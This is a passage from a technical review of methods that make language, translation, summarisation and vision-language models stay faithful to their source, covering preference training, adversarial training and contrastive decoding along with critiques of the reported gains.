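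On 600 science questions, a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 774 million parameters then made 6.5 percent fewer "knowledge-shortcut" errors. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, benefited little. Wang and colleagues counted these errors with their own detector, which looks for words in a wrong answer that are missing from the question and its context but appear in similar examples from the other datasets. When the right answer was "accessory organs" and the model wrote "adrenal and pancreatic gland", the detector attributed the error to the trivia set because similar examples there contained "gland", although a model could easily connect organs with glands without those examples.

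The pruning and the detector also rely on the same similarity measures, so the count is not independent evidence. A better test would use questions on which the resemblance misleads, such as comparisons of decimals that look like version numbers. Kang and Choi's filtering by co-occurrence is another reason for caution, since it made practically no difference on facts outside the fine-tuning set.

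### Adding documents with different answers

Developers can also add examples in which the usual answer is wrong. Stronger evidence from the source reduced the average loss by only about 0.02 because few of the singers' biographies contradicted the prior. If half of them contradicted it, the same improvement would initially reduce the loss by about 0.33, so training would reinforce that improvement far more.

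In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 such examples automatically, using the entity substitution that Longpre and colleagues had used for testing. Their program succeeded on 56.7 percent of the questions they started with and failed mostly when the answer was not a named entity.

All 200 examples in a quality check passed, but the check covered only mechanical points, such as whether the new name was present and the old one gone. In one passage, "Amritsar" replaced "Chicago", so the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and the White Sox became the Amritsar White Sox. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that some substitutions are implausible. A model that learns from these has to rely on one word of a passage even though the rest is evidence against it.

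The scientific papers that Xu and colleagues edited for their distillation experiment avoid most of this incoherence. When they trained a student on both versions of each paper, they also added a pair loss:

pair loss = Σ max(0, m − score of the supported answer + score of the other answer)

The sum covers the two versions, and an answer's score is the average log-probability of its tokens. The loss is zero only if, under each version, that version's answer scores higher than the other by at least m, which was 0.2. A student that ignores the paper gives each answer the same score under both versions, so its pair loss is at least 0.4 whichever answer it prefers.

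This loss raised accuracy on altered papers to 42.7 percent, recovering about two thirds of what ordinary distillation had lost. The pair loss seems to matter more than the extra documents, because a variant that used the paired papers without the pair loss scored 4.2 points lower, no better than ordinary distillation.

Showing the teacher the passage that contained the answer worked better still. The student, which never received this hint, reached 52.6 percent on altered papers and 60.6 percent on the originals. This method requires someone to mark the answer passage in every training document, but it does not require altered documents.

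### Rewarding a translator for beating its language model

Loss truncation cannot distinguish a reference that departs from its source from one that is merely unusual. Comparing the model with a language model that never receives the source might do so. Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, define the margin of each reference word as

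Δ = p(word | source, prefix) − p(word | prefix)

The margin is the translator's probability for a word minus the language model's. If the translator gives "Oslo" 0.40 and the language model gives it 0.03, the margin is 0.37. PMI uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead. The margin is necessarily small for a word like "minutes" that the prefix already makes almost certain.

Training has two stages. For 150,000 steps, the translator and the language model learn together, sharing their word vectors and output layer. The language model is a copy of the translator's decoder without cross-attention, and its loss counts for only a hundredth as much as the translator's. Miao and colleagues then fix the language model and train the translator for another 150,000 steps with an extra term:

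loss = −Σ log p + λ × Σ (1 − p) × M(Δ)

Here p is the translator's probability for the reference word, and λ is 5 or 8 depending on the language pair. M falls as the margin Δ grows, and the version that worked best was M(Δ) = (1 − Δ⁵)/2. The factor 1 − p reduces the penalty on words that the translator already predicts well. The finished translator does not use the language model, so it runs at its normal speed.

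Because of the fifth power, M is almost constant unless the margin is large, so the language model has little influence on this term. The term's slope measures how strongly it pushes p upwards. At p = 0.40, the slope is 0.52 if the language model gives the word a probability of 0.03, as for "Oslo", and 0.50 if it gives the word 0.40. For most words, the extra term is therefore close to a general incentive to raise the probability of the reference.

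A linear M gives the language model more influence, but it scored only 26.13 BLEU on Chinese-to-English translation, compared with 26.94 for a fifth-power M. Training with M fixed at one half would show how much of the improvement depends on the language model.

The language model's role is clearer in the rule for whole sentences. If the margin is negative for at least 30 percent of the words in a reference (40 percent for French), training skips the pair. For example, one Chinese sentence means that two people are twins but have very different characters. Its English reference is a question about how "your mother" kept the peace between "these two very different men", and more than half of the words in that reference have negative margins.

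The rule would keep "Oslo" in the earlier example because its margin is positive despite its high loss. But it would probably also keep an otherwise faithful sentence with one invented detail, since one detail rarely affects 30 percent of the words.

| BLEU score | English to German | English to French | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27.22 | 41.07 | 25.75 |
| Trained jointly with the language model | 27.97 | 41.14 | 25.90 |
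| Margin loss added | 28.47 | 41.56 | 26.94 |
| Sentence rule added | 28.58 | 41.70 | 27.25 |

The total gains were 1.36 points for German, 0.63 for French and 1.50 for Chinese. More than half the German gain came from joint training alone.

BLEU is weak evidence of faithfulness, since one wrong name lowers the score only a little and a different but correct wording can lower it more. BLEU scores differed little between Raunak and colleagues' hallucinating translation models and the one trained without mismatched pairs.

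Human ratings are more informative. Three annotators rated translations of 100 Chinese sentences from 1 to 5. Adequacy, or how well a translation preserves the meaning, rose from 4.04 to 4.41, and joint training alone accounted for only 0.08 of the gain. Fluency rose from 4.66 to 4.91, mostly because of joint training.

These results suggest that the objective improves ordinary translation, but they do not show how it affects hallucination on unfamiliar text or whether it helps when a pronoun contradicts a stereotype.

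### Training against the worst small change

The adversarial training in *AdvSumm* aims to stop small changes in the source, such as a different name, from changing unrelated parts of the summary. The encoder turns the article into vectors, e. The method calculates how the loss would change if each number in those vectors changed, and then moves every number a small step ε in the direction that increases the loss:

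e′ = e + ε × sign(∂loss/∂e)

The decoder has to produce the same reference from e′. The training does not use lists of names or countries, so in principle it could work against other associations too.

The researchers fine-tuned two summarisers on XSum and tested them on 71,763 of Ladhak and colleagues' biographies with swapped names. The table shows how often each summariser gave the wrong nationality for new names from each region. Back-translation, the alternative remedy, adds training articles machine-translated into German and back.

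| Summariser | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Overall | ROUGE-1 on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.84% | 7.55% | 13.41% | 0.92% | 5.61% | 43.45 |
| BART, back-translation | 1.08% | 4.75% | 8.69% | 1.32% | 3.96% | 41.91 |
| BART, adversarial training | 0.40% | 1.96% | 4.42% | 0.27% | 1.76% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.03% | 0.57% | 2.39% | 0.06% | 0.76% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, adversarial training | 0.02% | 0.38% | 2.33% | 0.16% | 0.72% | 37.86 |

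BART improved substantially on a test that breaks the association, although errors became slightly more common for a few pairs of countries, including Britain with Japan and Vietnam with the United States. Flan-T5 hardly improved overall, and its errors with African names increased, though from a very low rate. Ordinary Flan-T5 made fewer errors than the adversarially trained BART and had almost the same ROUGE score, so switching from BART to Flan-T5 would have helped more than adversarial training did.

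It is also unclear why BART improved. It may have copied more of the article, which Ladhak and colleagues had found goes with fewer nationality errors, or it may have mentioned nationality less often and so had fewer chances to get it wrong. Measuring how often each version copied text or mentioned a nationality would help to rule out these explanations. The adapters that Ladhak and colleagues tried roughly halved the errors and lowered ROUGE only slightly, whereas adversarial training lowered BART's ROUGE score by 3.4 points.

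The method did not stop the model from inventing facts in general. In a separate test on political news, one summary of a church shooting in Texas correctly reported two people killed but added three wounded, whom the source article did not mention. *AdvSumm* covers only encoder-decoder models because its method changes the vectors that pass from the encoder to the decoder. Most current chatbots have no separate encoder.

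### Preferring the answer in the document

Preference training shows a model a better and a worse response to the same prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), g is the increase in a response's log-probability since training began, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (g for the better response − g for the worse response))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the model gives the better response a higher probability relative to the worse one.

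*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to documents that contradict a model's memory. In one training passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is the US head of state. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The better response uses the passage to reach the answer Komšić, while the worse one uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

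When a passage contained one changed fact, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer 61.5 percent of the time before training and 92.3 percent after. Qwen2 7B rose from 24.0 to 74.3 percent. Even after training, none of the four models exceeded 55 percent on passages with several changed facts. The paper's largest reported improvement, 280 percent for Qwen2, is an average of relative gains, which looks large partly because one of the starting scores was only 10 percent.

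The models also improved on altered passages from Natural Questions, built with Longpre and colleagues' method. They gave the substitute answer 51 to 61 percent of the time before training and 89 to 98 percent after. Ordinary fine-tuning on the better responses alone made almost no difference, so the comparison with the worse response seems essential. A prompt that presented the passage as someone's opinion and added instructions achieved some of the gain without training, raising Qwen2 from 24.0 to 58.0 percent on passages with one changed fact.

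Preference training does not automatically make a model more responsive to its source. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to prefer responses without invented objects, giving the models a helpful caption with each image. They then removed the caption and measured how much the preference term inside the loss's sigmoid (σ) changed. For DPO and two of its variants, the change was close to zero for most examples, and they call these methods "context-blind".

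That description is too strong for DPO. Since g measures only the change since training began, an untrained model scores zero however much it uses the caption. The result shows that training did not increase the model's use of captions. The captions may have repeated what the image already showed. Still, models that scored higher hallucinated less. When Ko and colleagues added a loss term that rewards a larger difference between the two conditions, the share of responses with hallucinated objects fell by 36 percent in Qwen2-VL 2B, a small model.

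Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the reward depends only on the final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that such training made small models' reasoning less faithful to the source even when their answers were correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) adds a reward for responses that the context supports. Models trained this way on unrelated questions more often followed passages that contradicted common knowledge, but their average accuracy was slightly lower than with a reward for accuracy alone.

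### Documents that a model should reject

Bi and colleagues used training pairs in which the better response always agrees with a false passage. This is appropriate if the user wants to know what the passage states, but it could make a model rely too much on the passage when the user wants the truth. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites research in which models already relied too much on their context.

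Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the scores changed by no more than about two points. This shows that the models kept their own knowledge, but they answered without any document, so the test didn't measure whether they would use that knowledge to reject a bad document.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite kind of training, which teaches models to resist misleading hints. Each of its 1,000 questions had four versions, with no hint, a correct hint, a misleading hint or an irrelevant hint. The hints took forms such as a forum reply, a search result or a note from an answer key. When a model answered a question correctly without a hint, the misleading hint led it to a wrong answer in 10.5 percent of cases for GPT-5.5,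 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers then applied DPO to two small models. One version of the training used only misleading hints, and the other used all four kinds of prompt equally.

| Accuracy | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
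| Trained on all four kinds | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Trained on all four kinds | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% |

After training on misleading hints only, Llama was 14.5 points less accurate with a correct hint than with no hint. It had apparently learned to reject hints regardless of their content. Qwen's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because it could answer most of the questions without hints. Balanced training avoided the problem in both models and protected against misleading hints about as well as training on misleading hints only.

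Context-DPO could have the reverse side effect, since its training pairs are just as one-sided. Testing this would require giving its models some documents they should follow and others they should reject, with instructions that make clear whether the user wants the document's answer or the true one.

A warning in the prompt produced much of the improvement that balanced training did. When hints were misleading, it raised Qwen's accuracy to 80.2 percent and Llama's to 62.0 percent. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points when the hint was correct or absent.

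## Remedies at generation time: subtracting the prior

Retraining a model costs money, and most users of a finished model cannot do it. Contrastive decoding avoids retraining by changing only how the model chooses each word. The model makes two predictions, one with the source and one without a usable source, and the decoding rule favours words that the source makes more probable.

### How the subtraction works

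Suppose a biography gives a singer's birthplace as Oslo and the model has to continue "The singer was born in". The table shows three of its candidates.

| Next word | Probability with the biography | Probability without it | Ratio | Probability with the biography × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Oslo | 0.32 | 0.01 | 32 | 10.2 |
| A nonsense word | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.1 |

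Greedy decoding would choose "London". Ranking words by the ratio, which is the same as ranking by PMI, puts "Oslo" far above "London", but it puts the nonsense word above both. The biography made the nonsense word a hundred times more probable, though it is still very improbable. A vocabulary contains thousands of such words, and a model estimates their tiny probabilities poorly, so some will have large ratios by chance.

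A plausibility cut-off removes them. It keeps only the words that satisfy

p(y | x, prefix) ≥ β × (probability of the most probable word, given x and the prefix)

With β at the usual 0.1, the threshold here is 0.048. London and Oslo stay in, the nonsense word drops out, and Oslo wins.

Many methods use a milder rule, which adds the PMI to the ordinary log-probability instead of replacing it:

score(y) = log p(y | x, prefix) + α × [log p(y | x, prefix) − log p(y | prefix)]

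Setting α = 0 gives ordinary decoding, while α = 1 multiplies each probability by its ratio, as in the last column of the table. At α = 1, Oslo scores highest without a cut-off. However, if these are the only candidates, the nonsense word's share of the probability still grows about sevenfold, so it is more likely to be chosen when the model samples words at random.

The milder rule keeps the prior but gives the evidence more weight. Here the evidence favors Oslo by 20 to 1, but the prior favors London by 30 to 1, so London is more probable without the correction. With α = 1 the evidence counts twice, as 20 × 20 = 400 to 1, so Oslo becomes about 13 times as probable as London. This correction is sensible for a model that gives its evidence too little weight, but it exaggerates evidence that the model has already weighed correctly.

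Subtracting the prior also strengthens misleading evidence, such as the word "hot" in the "hot spring of 1988". Contrasting that sentence with a blank one would probably make the mistranslation more likely.

### Summaries

van der Poel and colleagues subtract the prior only when the summariser is uncertain, since they had found higher entropy at the start of unsupported passages. Their rule, conditional PMI decoding, is:

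score(y) = log p(y | x, prefix) − λ × log p(y | prefix) if the entropy is at least τ

score(y) = log p(y | x, prefix) otherwise

A separate language model supplies the prior. For BART, the researchers set λ to 0.66 and τ to 3.60. They compared the rule with ordinary beam search on XSum, using the same number of candidate summaries for both.

Scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness barely changed. BART's FACTScore rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while its FactCC score fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For a summariser without pretraining, FACTScore rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and FactCC fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its classifier was trained on XSum, whereas FactCC's was trained on CNN/DailyMail. They did not ask people to judge the summaries.

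They also rescored the 500 annotated reference summaries. Under the new rule, BART's average score for the first token of an unsupported passage fell by 0.13, compared with 0.07 for supported tokens. This is the intended effect, but it is not an independent test, because the researchers had chosen λ and τ partly to lower the scores of those same first tokens.

The entropy condition also prevents the rule from correcting confident errors. Even in the singer example, if the remaining probability of about 0.2 were spread evenly over a hundred other words, the entropy would be about 2.0, well below the threshold, and BART would still write "London".

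Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* that the prior should depend on the article's topic. In one example, the article quotes a forecast that many Scottish businesses will have a successful 2017, but the summary produced with conditional PMI decoding said that the Scottish Chambers of Commerce had "issued a warning about the outlook for the economy". A general language model gives "warning" a fairly low probability, so subtracting its prediction barely penalises the word. A language model conditioned on the topic of the economy should give "warning" a higher probability, which makes the penalty larger.

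Their rule therefore gives both models three keywords from the article, d:

score(y) = log p(y | x, d, prefix) − λ × log p(y | d, prefix)

As before, the subtraction applies only when entropy is high. On AlignScore, a faithfulness measure with a maximum of 100, BART scored 60.02 with beam search, 60.09 with conditional PMI decoding and 60.78 with the keywords. Using the article's first sentence instead of keywords raised the score to 61.45.

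Even this small gain may not come from the subtraction, because the summariser also receives the keywords, and the main comparisons do not include a version that adds them without subtracting anything. AlignScore also rewards copying. A random sentence from the article scored 97.64 as a summary. Chae and colleagues describe the improvements as "relatively modest", and when they checked 500 of the new summaries, they classed 46.4 percent as errors.

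### Answers from documents

Contrast has had much larger effects on questions about documents that contradict the model's memory. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the language model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won. Their method, context-aware decoding, uses the milder rule above. It runs the model once with the document and question and once with the question alone, which shows what the model would answer from memory.

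They tested it on Natural Questions, with both the original passages and Longpre and colleagues' altered ones. They also tested whether the model could give a familiar saying an unusual ending. For example, the prompt might ask for a quote that ends in "early" and then begin "Better late than", which the model is prone to complete with "never". In this test, the second run leaves out the instruction about the ending.

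| Percentage correct, ordinary → context-aware decoding | LLaMA 30B | Flan-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with a substituted answer | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Original passages | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |
| Sayings with an unusual ending | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

LLaMA's accuracy on the altered passages nearly quadrupled. Its accuracy also improved on the original passages, where the model's memory usually matches the document, so part of the gain must come from using documents better in general. Flan-T5, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, already used the passages well and had less to gain.

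Flan-T5 became slightly less accurate on the original passages. Shi and colleagues point out that its training data included Natural Questions, so what it had memorised was unusually helpful there. Later methods address such side effects. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent what it calls "neutral regression", and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes a factorised form of contrast to keep answers faithful to their context.

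Context-aware decoding also raised automatic faithfulness scores for summaries by all eight models tested. LLaMA 30B's score on one such measure, FactKB, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail.

### Translations

A translator can use another sentence as its contrast. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) pair each source sentence x with a random sentence x′ from the same test set. A translation that has lost touch with its source should be about as probable given either sentence. Their score for each word is

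score(y) = log [p(y | x, prefix) − λ × p(y | x′, prefix)]

with λ set to 0.7. Because the rule subtracts probabilities before taking the logarithm, it does not boost improbable words. If the random source gave the same predictions as the blank one in the singer example, London would keep 0.48 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.27 and Oslo 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.31. The nonsense word would stay at about 0.001, so this rule needs no cut-off.

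One random sentence crudely estimates the average over all possible sources, but it seems to be enough. Using three sentences raised the translation score by only 0.1 points.

The experiments covered two multilingual translators in 57 directions, mostly between languages with little training data. A translation counted as defective if it scored below 10 out of 100 on chrF2, which compares short sequences of characters with those in the reference translation. In M2M-100, the larger system, the share of defective translations fell from 7.3 to 2.4 percent, and the share of translations that repeat a phrase in a loop fell from 9.3 to 2.0 percent.

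Subtracting the predictions made for another sentence does not stop a system from writing in the wrong language. With this method, the number of M2M-100 translations wrongly written in English rose from 260 to 375, out of 57,684. Sennrich and colleagues therefore added language contrast, which also subtracts the predictions made with the wrong target language selected. This cut the number wrongly in English to 88 and the share of defective translations to 1.2 percent.

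Source contrast lowered the average chrF2 score from 61.3 to 60.8 for translation between English and German or French, where M2M-100 produced almost no defective translations. The researchers used the same λ everywhere and suggest adjusting or switching off the contrast for some language pairs.

### Pictures

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, add random noise to the photograph for the second run. Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), applies the milder rule with α = 1 and a cut-off of β = 0.1. The noise is meant to hide the evidence and leave the model's usual associations. In their example, a photograph of a black banana, "black" becomes less probable as the noise increases, and the model shifts towards "yellow" and "green".

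The reported gains were as high as 7.4 points on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, using a measure that combines precision and recall. The baseline was direct sampling, under which a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 still gets it wrong one time in ten.

NoLan, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, leaves the picture out altogether. Its basic version sets α to 1. NoLan-Plus adjusts α at each word using γ, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, taken in both directions:

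α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so α lies between 0.8 and 1.6. α is largest when the predictions with and without the picture are most alike, which Ren and colleagues had found to be typical of wrong answers. In practice α may vary only slightly, since the average divergences they measured give an α of about 1.59 for LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers and 1.45 for its right ones.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use an unrelated photograph in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*. They point out that a noisy copy still shows some of the original objects, so subtracting its prediction also removes some of the correct evidence. An unrelated photograph avoids this problem unless both images contain the same thing. If both show a person, the contrast will lower the score of a correct word such as "person".

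The method also avoids disrupting grammar. If the two pictures lead to almost identical predictions for the next word, the word probably doesn't depend on either picture, so the model uses ordinary decoding. Otherwise, it applies the contrast with an α between 1 and 3.

### Sham treatments on POPE

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, repeated the POPE tests with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. On the random version with MSCOCO photographs, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent and its share of "yes" answers from 39.2 to 46.4 percent, closer to the correct 50 percent.

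On the adversarial version with photographs from another collection, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often, 54.0 percent of the time. VCD raised this rate to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

In these tests, noise mostly made the model say "no", although Leng and colleagues had assumed it would make the model report objects that are not there. On the MSCOCO questions, the model said "yes" only 28.2 percent of the time when given the noisy pictures. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes", which helps a model that says "no" too often and harms one that does not.

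To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues tried two sham treatments that don't use a second picture. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the same MSCOCO questions, the second treatment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 89.6 percent, more than VCD did. With the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 90.2 percent with the added sentence and 89.2 percent with VCD.

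The cut-off accounts for another part of the published gains, because it turns sampling into greedy decoding on questions where it leaves only one possible answer. In one example, LLaVA is asked whether a photograph shows a mobile phone. It gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so direct sampling answers wrongly 8.8 percent of the time. A cut-off at a tenth of the top probability (9.12 percent) removes "yes" and guarantees the right answer.

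Yin and colleagues then combined sampling with the cut-off alone, using the GQA photographs.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on POPE with GQA photographs | Sampling | Sampling with the cut-off | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random version | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Popular version | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| Adversarial version | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% |

The cut-off explains almost all of the gain on the popular and adversarial versions of POPE, but only 1.6 of the 2.8 points on the random version. Compared with greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA's scores on three other benchmarks and raised CHAIRₛ, the share of captions with an invented object, from 21.6 to 25.4 percent.

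NoLan's results look similar to those of greedy decoding. On the MSCOCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5 7B with NoLan-Plus scored 87.1, 85.8 and 83.8 percent on the three versions of POPE. Greedy decoding scored 87.1, 85.8 and 83.6 percent in Yin and colleagues' tests. These figures come from different papers, so small differences in set-up may affect the comparison.

Ren and colleagues' other measurements fit the same explanation. NoLan-Plus reduced the average entropy of LLaVA's predictions on POPE from 0.65 to 0.38, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. It also raised precision and recall. A shift towards "yes" would normally raise recall but lower precision, whereas removing random mistakes can improve both.

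### Measuring the adjustment itself

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the contrast distinguishes invented objects from real ones. They took LLaVA-1.5 7B's "yes" answers to POPE questions, of which 257 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct, and measured how far VCD moved the model's preference between "yes" and "no" for each. A useful adjustment would push the hallucinations towards "no" and leave the correct answers unchanged.

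VCD's adjustment separated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. It pushed 96.5 percent of the hallucinations further towards "yes". Two related methods did somewhat better. Instruction contrastive decoding, which adds a misleading instruction instead of noise, reached 0.639. Self-introspective decoding, which keeps only the least informative parts of the picture in the second run, reached 0.691. It still pushed hallucinations towards "yes", but less strongly than correct answers.

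An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too insensitive to detect a selective adjustment. To check this, the researchers built an artificial adjustment from a probe that predicts from the model's hidden states whether the object is present. Its AUC, calculated the same way, was 0.885. They also mixed small amounts of a selective adjustment into VCD's own, and the test detected amounts 1/24 the size of VCD's average adjustment.

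Another control replaced VCD's adjustment with one constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86 percent accuracy, compared with 85.49 for greedy decoding and 85.04 for VCD. Bendre and colleagues picked it using the same questions they tested it on, which favours it slightly. But replacing each of VCD's adjustments with their average also raised accuracy, to 86.48 percent. The variation in the adjustments from one picture to another, which is the only part that could contain visual evidence, made the answers worse.

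For captions, the researchers compared the methods on 500 photographs.

| Captions with an invented object (CHAIRₛ) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

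Greedy decoding was best on every model. VCD includes the same cut-off as the fourth row but did worse than the cut-off alone, so the contrast itself seems to have hurt performance.

In a final test, random numbers with a similar average and spread replaced VCD's adjustments, while the cut-off stayed in place. LLaVA's rate fell to 51.4 percent, well below VCD's 57.2. For self-introspective decoding, the random numbers made practically no difference (51.5 percent against 51.8). Random numbers carry no information about the image, so their apparent advantage over the cut-off alone (51.4 percent against 53.4) suggests that differences of about two points are not meaningful here.

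One of the paper's arguments is weaker because it relies on the object words that LLaVA wrote with VCD. The contrast had raised the scores of 66.5 percent of the invented ones and 61.1 percent of the real ones. But a word is more likely to appear in the caption if the contrast has raised its score, so both figures will tend to be high. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose them, VCD raised the scores of 49.7 percent of the invented objects and 53.3 percent of the real ones, so it still barely distinguished between them.

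### What speaks for visual contrast

Self-introspective decoding is a partial exception. Among the leading candidates in LLaVA's captions, it raised the scores of 58.7 percent of the real objects and lowered those of 61.2 percent of the invented ones. Contrastive decoding should produce this pattern, but Bendre and colleagues did not find it in the two newer models.

The best evidence for subtracting the prior comes from Zhao and colleagues' use of unrelated photographs. LLaVA-1.5 invented an object in 54.6 percent of its captions with ordinary sampling, 59.8 percent with VCD and 43.8 percent with an unrelated photograph. Zhao and colleagues used sampling with the cut-off, so the cut-off cannot explain why their method did so much better than VCD. Their captions also mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, so the model had not simply become more cautious.

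That 10.8-point reduction is larger than the 7.4 points that greedy decoding achieved with LLaVA in Bendre and colleagues' tests. On Qwen2.5-VL, greedy decoding achieved the larger reduction, 8.4 points compared with 1.8 for the unrelated photograph. Zhao and colleagues' main tables do not include greedy decoding, so a direct comparison on the same photographs would be more informative.

*Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares its method with greedy decoding. On LLaVA-1.5, the method scored higher on questions about the existence, colour and position of objects, and the same on counting. On MiniGPT-4, it scored higher on existence and counting but lower on colour and position. There were only 120 samples, but random sampling errors in the baseline cannot explain the gains, because greedy decoding does not choose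 tokens at random.

The criticism is therefore strong against VCD and the POPE results used to support it, but it does not prove that every visual contrast fails. Bendre and colleagues measured the internals of only one model, from 2023, and tested captioning only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Whether the text methods have the same problem

The explanation based on greedy decoding does not apply to most of the text results. Van der Poel, Chae and their colleagues compared their rules with beam search, which already looks for probable outputs and does not sample. Sennrich and colleagues also used beam search. In their tests on altered passages and sayings, Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the contrast, and their formula has no cut-off.

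Their summaries are more exposed to the criticism. Both versions sampled from the most probable words that together make up 90 percent of the probability. The contrast can make predictions more concentrated, as it did in NoLan, so the summaries may have improved partly because the model made fewer random choices. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much of the improvement came from this.

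A uniform shift between two answers cannot explain the text results either. Adding the same number to the score of every "yes" can raise accuracy on POPE, but no single shift could make LLaMA give a different substituted name for each altered passage, because the name has to come from the document. Favouring one fixed answer also would not turn a looping translation into one that resembles its reference.

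A subtler version of the objection still applies to context-aware decoding, because the contrast strengthens a document's statements whether they are true or false. The tests with altered passages always count the document's answer as correct, so any method that makes the model copy from documents will score well, even if it cannot tell a reliable document from an unreliable one.

The text methods also have less to correct in newer models. Context-aware decoding helped most with LLaMA, which had only been pretrained. The recent chat models that Jeripity Venkata tested mostly followed the document without contrastive decoding, and almost always did so when instructed to.
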